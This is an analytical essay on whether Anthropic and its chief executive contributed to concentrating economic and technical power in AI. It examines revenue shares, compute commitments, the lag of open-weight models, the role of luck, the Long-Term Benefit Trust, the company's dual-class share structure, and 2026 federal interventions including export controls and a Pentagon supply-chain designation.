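Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every company would prefer an industry-wide slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing no matter what its rivals do, because it must keep up if they race and can take the lead if they slow down. They then all race and end up with the outcome they like less.

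Refusing to take part might also have achieved very little. Suppose ten teams could build a frontier company, but training costs left room for only four. If one team abstained, four others would still lead. The number of leaders would fall only if at least seven abstained, and that would concentrate power further. On these assumptions, Amodei could have changed who led the industry, and perhaps how careful it was, by not founding Anthropic, but he could not have spread power more widely.

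The weak point in this argument is its reliance on the ten teams. Amodei can't rely much on the fact that others were racing anyway, because he helped persuade them to race. In 2019 few people believed in scaling laws, and he helped to change that. When Kamath asked whether OpenAI hadn't believed in them too, Amodei answered, "Well, yeah — we succeeded." Other researchers would probably have reached the same conclusion eventually, so he may mainly have affected the timing. But a few more years could have mattered a good deal to governments that were slow to react.

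The critics can also say that when people act deliberately and can foresee the result, the result is not an accident. Pollution, which Amodei himself brought up, is an example. Suppose twenty factories pour waste into a river and the fish die. People would not call that an accident, because the owners knew what the waste would do. This is so even though each owner could say that nobody chose the outcome, since none of them wanted a dirty river and closing any one factory would not have cleaned it. Philosophers distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee, and generally hold them answerable for both, though a good enough reason can justify a foreseen harm.

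Amodei told Kamath that at Anthropic's founding he expected "enormous" economic and geopolitical consequences, but that doesn't establish that he foresaw a few companies holding the power. He already accepted the scaling laws, though, and it is easy to infer from them that costs would rise to a level only a few companies could pay, so the result was foreseeable even if he didn't foresee it. There are also far fewer leading AI companies than factories in the example, so each contributes more to the result.

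The example helps Amodei in one way, because an owner who wants a clean river will do little good by closing one factory and may do more by campaigning for a rule that binds all twenty and then obeying it. Amodei says he is doing something like that. Such campaigning could justify keeping the factory open, but it would not make the pollution accidental.

The word "accident" also fits the early research on scaling laws better than it fits 2026. By February Amodei was telling Kamath about a concentration of power "that's happening here", and nine months later Anthropic went to the stock market for more money. The company may well have needed the money to keep up with its rivals, but by then its chief executive knew that growth was concentrating power.

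## Evidence on how concentrated the industry is and how much was chance

According to one estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI were together earning about half of all generative AI revenue by August 2026. Both had grown about as fast as any company of their size ever has. This supports Amodei's remark that AI power is concentrating. But the two companies have changed places since he made it, and open-weight models trail the leaders by a few months, so no company's position looks secure. The role of chance is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun the industry's history to see who else might have won.

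### Shares of revenue

AI companies' revenue is usually given as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $5 billion in one month is a run rate of $60 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, puts Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On these figures, Anthropic's share would be about 32.5% and OpenAI's about 20%.

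Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal companies score 100. Anthropic and OpenAI alone contribute

32.5² + 20² ≈ 1,456.

The remaining 47.5% of the market can add almost nothing or a great deal, depending on who has it.

| Who has the other 47.5% | Index for the whole market |
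|---|---|
| A great many tiny companies | about 1,460 |
| Five companies of equal size | about 1,910 |
| One company | about 3,710 |

In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated if it scored above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Generative AI could be above or below that threshold, probably depending on Google's share. Standard Oil's 90% share of refining would have given that market a score of at least 8,100.

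The result also depends on what counts as the market. Many companies build products on another company's model. If one of them charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $60 of it, adding up everyone's revenue counts $160 for $100 of customer spending and understates Anthropic's share. Among companies that sell access to leading closed models, the pair's share is probably well above half. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts only four substantive sellers of that kind.

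Accounting makes Anthropic look bigger relative to its rivals. Anthropic books revenue gross, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out. If a reseller charges $100 for Claude and keeps $20, a company that books gross records $100, while one that books net records $80. This could exaggerate Anthropic's lead but is unlikely to explain all of it, since resellers would have to keep almost 40% of Anthropic's gross revenue to bring $65 billion down to $40 billion.

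The figures for OpenAI are even less reliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, which would have put it roughly level with Anthropic. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* put it at $50 billion, so any market share calculated from the first figure would have been badly wrong.

Amodei said that power was concentrating, but by market share the industry has mostly become less concentrated. You and Bye's figures imply that Anthropic had roughly a seventh of its and OpenAI's combined revenue at the end of 2024. It had 30% a year later and about 62% by October 2026. OpenAI once dominated the market, which now has two very large companies, with Google close behind them in technology. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also found that the market for running language models had become less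 concentrated since 2023.

These companies have become a larger part of the economy. Their combined run rate rose from about $7 billion at the end of 2024 to about $131 billion in October 2026. A few companies can gain power over everybody else while becoming more equal to one another, and that is probably closer to what worried Amodei. But $131 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, so his expectation that these companies will "power so much of the economy" is still a forecast.

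### Compute and capital

Spending on compute is a better guide to who can build the next AI models than revenue, which shows what customers pay for today's. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter, which means compute and infrastructure spending equaled nearly 60% of revenue.

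Anthropic's filings show $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

These commitments support Amodei's structural argument, because very few newcomers could match them. He thought $100 billion might be enough to enter the industry, and Anthropic has already committed nine times that. But the commitments also make Anthropic vulnerable. It has promised its suppliers more each year than it now earns, so if its growth stopped, it would have to renegotiate with them or ask investors for more money.

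Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Big Technology (2025), a newsletter that interviewed Amodei and many of his colleagues, reported that the total raised was nearly $20 billion in the summer of 2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. So investors supplied about six-sevenths of the $141 billion in roughly fifteen months, and the stock market listing then added $81.3 billion. These sums show how much a rival would have to raise, but not Anthropic's share of all AI investment.

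### How fast "almost overnight" was

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | — | $1 billion | — |
| Summer 2025 | nearly $4.5 billion | $13 billion | $61 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | — |
| February 2026 (Kamath's figures) | $15 billion | — | $380–400 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | — | $965 billion |
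| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | — |
| October–November 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The May revenue figure comes from Fortune (2026), which also reports OpenAI's most recent valuation at that time, $852 billion. A second Fortune article (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation. By then, just over three months after Amodei spoke to Kamath, investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

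Most of the 25-fold rise in Anthropic's valuation came from revenue growth rather than investors' growing excitement. Revenue grew 18-fold between the summer of 2025 and the listing, while the valuation went from about 14 times run rate to between 18 and 19 times. The valuation is still volatile. According to CBS News, the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, up from the offer price of $83, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so the company lost more than $300 billion in value between the day's high and the close.

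Forecasters did not expect growth this fast. Todd (2026) checked a set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. So "almost overnight" is fair even by the standards of people who were watching closely.

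Revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after more than doubling in the quarter before. At that slower rate, it would still more than quadruple in a year. You and Bye think the surge may have come from a single advance, when AI agents became good enough at programming late in 2025, and that growth could slow once companies have adopted them. If frontier revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, so either growth has to slow or the economy has to change radically.

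### Changes of leader, and open-weight models close behind

The technical lead changes more often than the lead in revenue. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October 2026, although only selected users had access to the model. Three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's newest model was third. All three companies were already among the leaders, and the membership of that group changes much less often than the order within it.

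Open-weight models are the most likely way for outsiders to gain technical power. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag using another Artificial Analysis index, which allows comparisons over several years. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were published. When the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, its score of 337 matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. No open model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and Fable 5.2 had reached 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

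Raschka's method slightly understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. When an open model's performance falls between that of two closed models, the method measures the lag from the release of the later, better one. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so it counts as 71 days behind. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compared models on its own set of tests, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

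Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new work. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, and including them would make the lag longer.

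To show how much less open models can do, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts their lag in months into a difference in the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It estimates that the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, and says that either kind will do for work of under eight hours. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software, but its estimate of the lag, about 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

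Open models would therefore make it hard for a frontier company to overcharge for last year's abilities, or to keep them from anyone with the chips to run a copy, but the company can still decide who gets its newest ones. If AI can speed up research as much as Amodei expects, even a few months of exclusive use could be very valuable, and the same lag between closed and open models matters more as progress gets faster.

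### Why cheap older models and costly new ones both sell

The price of any given level of AI ability is falling rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests fell by about 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold in a year.

The leading companies are growing fast even though their product loses more than nine-tenths of its price every year. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. At the average rate of decline, prices would have fallen to less than an eighth of their January level in that time. If customers had wanted only what they bought in January, they would have had to buy about 76 times as much of it to produce that growth. More likely, many of them moved on to harder work that the older models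 couldn't do.

An invented example shows why they would pay for that. Suppose a programming fault costs a company $400 of an engineer's time if the AI fails to fix it. An old model charges 10 cents and succeeds half the time, and a new one charges $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. The expected costs are

- old model: $0.10 + 0.5 × $400 = $200.10
- new model: $5 + 0.2 × $400 = $85.

The new model's price is fifty times the old one's, but it is still much cheaper to use. If a failure cost only $1, as it might with a routine summary, using the old model would cost $0.60 and using the new one $5.20. Both models can therefore find customers. Interconnects describes the same division in the real market, where open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

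Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of ability falls by 66% a quarter at first, and by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers, until competitors catch up. This helps explain why Anthropic has committed so much money to compute.

Falling prices don't necessarily take business away from the leaders, though. Roodman and Bye's most dramatic example is a science test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for four hundredths of a cent. The economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they appear to, because the leaders are also making old abilities cheaper. Customers gain either way, but if they buy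 the cheap model from the same company as the expensive one, economic power doesn't spread.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price fall. That could be true of some companies, but it is less convincing for Anthropic, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A better objection is that even when a model scores well on a test, somebody still has to check its work, and the cost of checking has probably not fallen 13-fold in a year.

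### Luck and decision in the founding of Anthropic

Amodei's claim about "a certain randomness" needs a different kind of evidence, because revenue figures don't show who else could have won. One can ask what would probably have happened if an event that seems to have mattered had gone the other way. The answers are guesses, but some are much better supported than others.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020 mainly by choice rather than by chance. Big Technology describes a long quarrel. Amodei led the GPT-3 project and had 50 to 60% of the company's compute for it, but he didn't control model releases, hiring or how OpenAI presented itself to the public. His colleague Jack Clark says they spent half their time trying to convince other people. They left because they had lost the argument, and they knew what they wanted to build.

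Luck had more to do with whether Anthropic's founders were in a position to leave OpenAI and with how they found the money. Baidu's researchers were unsure about Amodei's application in 2014 because his background was in biology, until one of them read some of his code and urged the others to hire him. At Baidu he first saw the smooth trends behind the scaling laws. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had met him socially and became one of Anthropic's first investors. Schmidt says that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" and has to judge the people. Sam Bankman-Fried was another early backer. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so if Anthropic had needed the money a year later, it would have had to raise it elsewhere.

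Clark told Big Technology that much of this felt "inevitable" to people on the inside, because they had done the work on scaling laws and could see that the models would get good. His account is evidence that scale would have produced powerful models with or without Anthropic, but poor evidence that Anthropic was bound to be among the leaders. He was speaking in 2025, after the company had succeeded, and founders who had the same conviction but failed seldom give such interviews. Inflection AI, another start-up with famous founders, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff less than a year later.

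Scale also poorly explains who took the lead first. Google's researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had far more money and compute than OpenAI. But Google "mostly sat on" the transformer, as Big Technology puts it, while OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Google's resources later let it recover, and it held first place for a time in October 2026. This suggests that scale determines which companies can stay in contention more than which of them is ahead in a given year.

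The departure may also have changed how concentrated the industry is. If the founders had stayed and OpenAI had earned what the two companies earn separately, it would have had 52.5% of the market in August 2026. That would add 2 × 32.5 × 20 = 1,300 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and put the market above the antitrust agencies' threshold however the rest of it was divided. This calculation is too simple, because the rivalry pushed both companies to grow, and some of Anthropic's customers might have gone to Google. Still, a quarrel among colleagues probably made economic power in AI less concentrated, which suggests that Amodei's "randomness" can spread power as well as concentrate it.

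### The early Claude and the success of ChatGPT

The turning point Amodei has been most definite about is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back an early Claude. He says the company probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. This is plausible, since OpenAI took that lead a few months later with a similar product. But Anthropic might have released Claude first and then been unable to keep up with demand. A free chatbot with tens of millions of users needs a great deal of compute, which OpenAI could get from Microsoft, and Anthropic was trying to stay below 150 employees until the middle of 2023.

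Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses. Amodei told Big Technology that this could be lucrative and that demanding customers would push the company to build better models. He said an improvement from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry means little to most chatbot users but a lot to a drug company. Coding agents became the industry's fastest-growing product around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's within months. The strategy was deliberate, but it was at least partly luck that programming, where Anthropic was strong, turned out to be the first kind of work for which businesses would pay so much.

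Anthropic had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race, but the race started anyway. The company delayed it by some months at most. Several other developers had similar models or could soon have built them, so scaling would very likely have led to a popular chatbot by 2023 or 2024, whatever Anthropic did.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, and it had a million users within five days. Developers could already pay to use closely related models, but for ChatGPT OpenAI decided to add a simple chat window and let people use it free. According to You and Bye, GPT-3 had earned OpenAI tens of millions of dollars a year at most, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. The size of the public's response was luck from OpenAI's point of view, because the company had no good way to predict it.

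ChatGPT is the best available test of whether early luck locks in a winner, as it does in Arthur's model. OpenAI gained more customers, money and public attention than any rival, and it also earned more for about three years, until Anthropic passed it in 2026. Either the advantage of having customers was weaker than Arthur's model requires, or it applied more to consumers, who get used to one app, than to businesses, which can switch suppliers when a better AI model comes out. Chance had a large effect on who led in 2023 and apparently a much smaller one on who led in 2026.

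We cannot tell from a single history how many leaders there would have been with different luck. The market for open-weight models is the closest thing to a second trial, because many of its leading companies are Chinese and had different founders, different investors and fewer chips. Interconnects reports that many more developers compete there than in the market for closed models, but that adoption is "brutally concentrated". This is some evidence that users settle on a few models regardless of who founded the companies. But the two markets are not independent, because the Chinese companies could study ChatGPT and Claude and, by Amodei's account, train on the outputs of American models.

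## Whether the checks Amodei names limit that power

When Amodei told Kamath of his discomfort, he named two checks, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and government. The trust has the formal power to replace most of Anthropic's directors, but no case of it opposing management has become public. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market within days, but it acted through the executive branch, without the deliberation by elected representatives that Amodei's answer implied.

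### How the trust is supposed to work

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how an ordinary corporation differs. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong owner, he offered so much that their duty to shareholders obliged them to sell, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other things.

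The law lets Anthropic's directors put the public first but rarely requires them to. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public interest, so a worker who loses a job to Claude cannot.

Who the directors are therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic created the trust to choose some of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who select and remove part of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now elects four of the board's seven members.

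If the trustees thought Amodei was acting recklessly, they could replace those four directors with people willing to dismiss him. Otherwise they mostly give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They do get advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That notice would give their directors time to object.

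### The trustees and their independence

Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic went public in November. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined on 9 July (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

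According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Anthropic has said that the trustees consult the company about appointments, and they must also notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that she can serve on it because Nasdaq exempts any "controlled company" from its usual requirement that the nominating committee be independent, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board.

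The trust's fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports the move without suggesting wrongdoing. But the trustees' independence depends on their having nothing to gain from the company, which isn't true of a trustee who might later want a senior job there.

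*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that two earlier trustees left for other work. Jason Matheny resigned in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy work, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a government institute. None of the current four trustees made a career in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That matters less for the worry about concentrated power that Amodei expressed to Kamath. A former central banker may be well suited to restraining a powerful executive, even if he has to rely on others to tell him whether a model is dangerous.

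### A majority that lasted a few weeks

Amodei told Kamath in February that the trust appoints a majority of the board. The trust had gained the right to elect four directors that month, but its appointees did not make up a majority until 14 April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said then that directors chosen by the trust "now make up a majority".

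The trust's directors lost their majority about a month later. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, loops reports. That left three directors from the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the chief executive, whom the trust was supposed to check, had the deciding vote on such ties whenever the trust's three directors voted against the other three.

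The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. They did not, which suggests that they saw no urgent disagreement with management or did not think they might need the majority at short notice. Anthropic made very large decisions in these months, including preparations for its listing.

Anthropic's trustees may have changed the company's plans without outsiders knowing. But a check that works only through private advice depends on whether the chief executive listens. Formal power can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger if they acted against a popular founder.

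### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold about $119.5 billion of stock, including shares sold privately to seven suppliers and business partners, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, sets out five classes of shares and separates rights to profits from voting rights.

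| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and the founders | yes | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | a company owned by the seven founders | no | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | the trust | no | elects four of seven directors |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, except where the law requires |
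| E | employees other than the founders | no | certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of these directors and outside investors elected one. The founders' single share now decides all three elections. New shares cannot dilute it, and Anthropic warns that buyers generally won't affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

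In the year that Amodei said he was uncomfortable with the power of a few people, his company gave its seven co-founders formal control of its shareholder votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the change. Such share structures are common in technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But the change weakens one of The Economist's reasons for ranking Amodei far below Henry Ford, because a small stake in Anthropic no longer implies little control over it.

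But Amodei cannot use the founders' share on his own. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among the public's shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust may matter most after the founders have gone.

The arrangement also keeps Amazon and Google from having a strong say in the decisions of Anthropic, a rival. After the sale Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Both still have some influence because they supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts cover matters such as what happens when rent goes unpaid.

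### Who could overrule the trust

Critics have long doubted that the trust's powers are secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that stockholders might be able to overrule it, because Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of them change the trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders could not tell how large that supermajority had to be, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

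loops read the charter in force before the listing and found no way for stockholders to remove the trust's special share unless the trustees agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the unpublished agreement. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, said that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

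Four days later Anthropic filed its plans for the listing. Mowshowitz concludes from them that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust supervises can overrule it whenever they agree. The trust would still restrain Amodei if he lost the support of his co-founders or his staff, which fits his phrase about "one single person" quite well. It would restrain Anthropic as a whole much less, and a company can gain too much power even when everyone who works there agrees.

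The trust also cannot reduce concentration in the industry, because it has no authority over OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. If it made Anthropic withdraw its best model, most customers would probably go to one of those companies, and economic power would end up in fewer hands. The trust could make Anthropic more careful, which may be valuable, but only a rule that covers all the leading companies could limit their combined power.

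### The executive order and the withdrawal of two models

Only a government can make such a rule. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump would have needed a statute to require licences lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

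Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain from American companies. The licence requirement for foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether, probably because an online service cannot easily establish every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Although it complied, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

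These events show that public power can restrain frontier companies, and can do so far faster than antitrust law restrained Standard Oil. But they had little effect on economic power. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly that summer, even though its best models were unavailable for 19 days.

The interventions may even have concentrated technical power a little. When only vetted organisations can use a new model, they get a head start over everyone else, and the government chooses them. The government also sees the strongest models before the public does. If a few months' lead in AI is as valuable as Amodei thinks, up to 30 days of early access has some value too, especially when the model is very good at hacking.

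### Licensing without a law

Commentators who seldom agree described the result as licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, said that the framework was "voluntary" only in name, and that the administration had reportedly finalised it in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in October by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, described the system in the same way.

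This falls short of what Amodei had asked for. He told Kamath that governments and the people who elect them should have a say. The June decisions had some democratic basis, since voters elected Trump and Congress gave the executive its powers over exports. But Congress did not debate whether to license AI models, and voters cannot judge a framework they are not allowed to read. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies' affairs without clear rules.

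Amodei's June essay had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in the same month the government used roughly that power against his company. Anthropic's proposal differed in its safeguards, which included independent evaluators and possibly the courts. Under such rules, a company would know in advance what tests its model had to pass, and someone other than the official who wanted to block it would examine the evidence.

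Those safeguards limit the government as well as the companies, which was a large part of the essay's argument. A president who can hold back any model for unpublished reasons can reward friendly companies and punish others. A company might then drop a safety policy or a public criticism to get its next model approved.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was less worried about Anthropic's model than interested in hurting a company it had been feuding with for almost a year. The administration also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, without any comparable feud, which counts against a purely personal explanation. However, OpenAI negotiated a limited release, while Anthropic had to withdraw its models from everyone. Security fears and hostility may both have played a part, and published criteria would have made it much easier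 to tell them apart.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The feud began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

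Unlike the June interventions, this one went before judges, who disagreed with each other. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version based on a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

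The majority's reasoning applies to the power Amodei described to Kamath. A customer that relies on a company's model is subject to whatever changes the company makes to it, and even the American military was uncomfortable with that. But almost every company that sells a closed model can influence it in the same way. If that ability alone were enough for a designation, the government could have designated OpenAI or Google too, but it designated only the company that had asked for limits on the government's own conduct.

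Whether this result was good for the balance of power depends on whether one fears private companies or the state more. Someone more worried about companies can welcome a ruling that one of them may not dictate terms to an elected government, but others will notice that the government punished a supplier for objecting to mass surveillance. Amodei says he fears both, which is an awkward position here because the Pentagon saw his company's attempt to check the government as private power that needed checking.

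| Federal action | What it limited | Who can end it | How it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | the timing of major releases | the president or Congress | companies have complied with a framework that is officially voluntary |
| Export controls, 12 June | foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | the Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic's military business | the Pentagon or the courts | one court ruled against it and another upheld it |

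None of these actions limits the size or number of AI companies. A later president could also reverse all three, along with any protection they give the public, without asking Congress.

### The founders' pledge to give away 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have also each promised to give up 80% of their Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg, or 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News. The difference is probably small for now, because nearly all of their wealth must be in Anthropic.

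Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, those were worth

240 million × $83 ≈ $19.9 billion.

Giving away 80% would leave Amodei about $4 billion, slightly more than Forbes's January estimate of his whole fortune. The seven founders' gifts would total about $112 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

A public promise of this kind is hard to enforce. A charity can sometimes sue a donor who breaks a specific commitment, but a general pledge gives no particular charity a claim. Each founder could therefore abandon it and lose little except reputation. It is too early to say whether they will keep it, since their shares began trading publicly only in November. The company has gone further with its own stock. It put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund,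 which Kahn says will donate to charities and may support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Keeping their promise in full would hardly affect the founders' control of Anthropic. At the offer price, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the founders own a little over 9% of the company. They have 50.1% of the general vote, and would still have it if they gave away 80% of their shares and owned less than 2%. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say in how the group votes.

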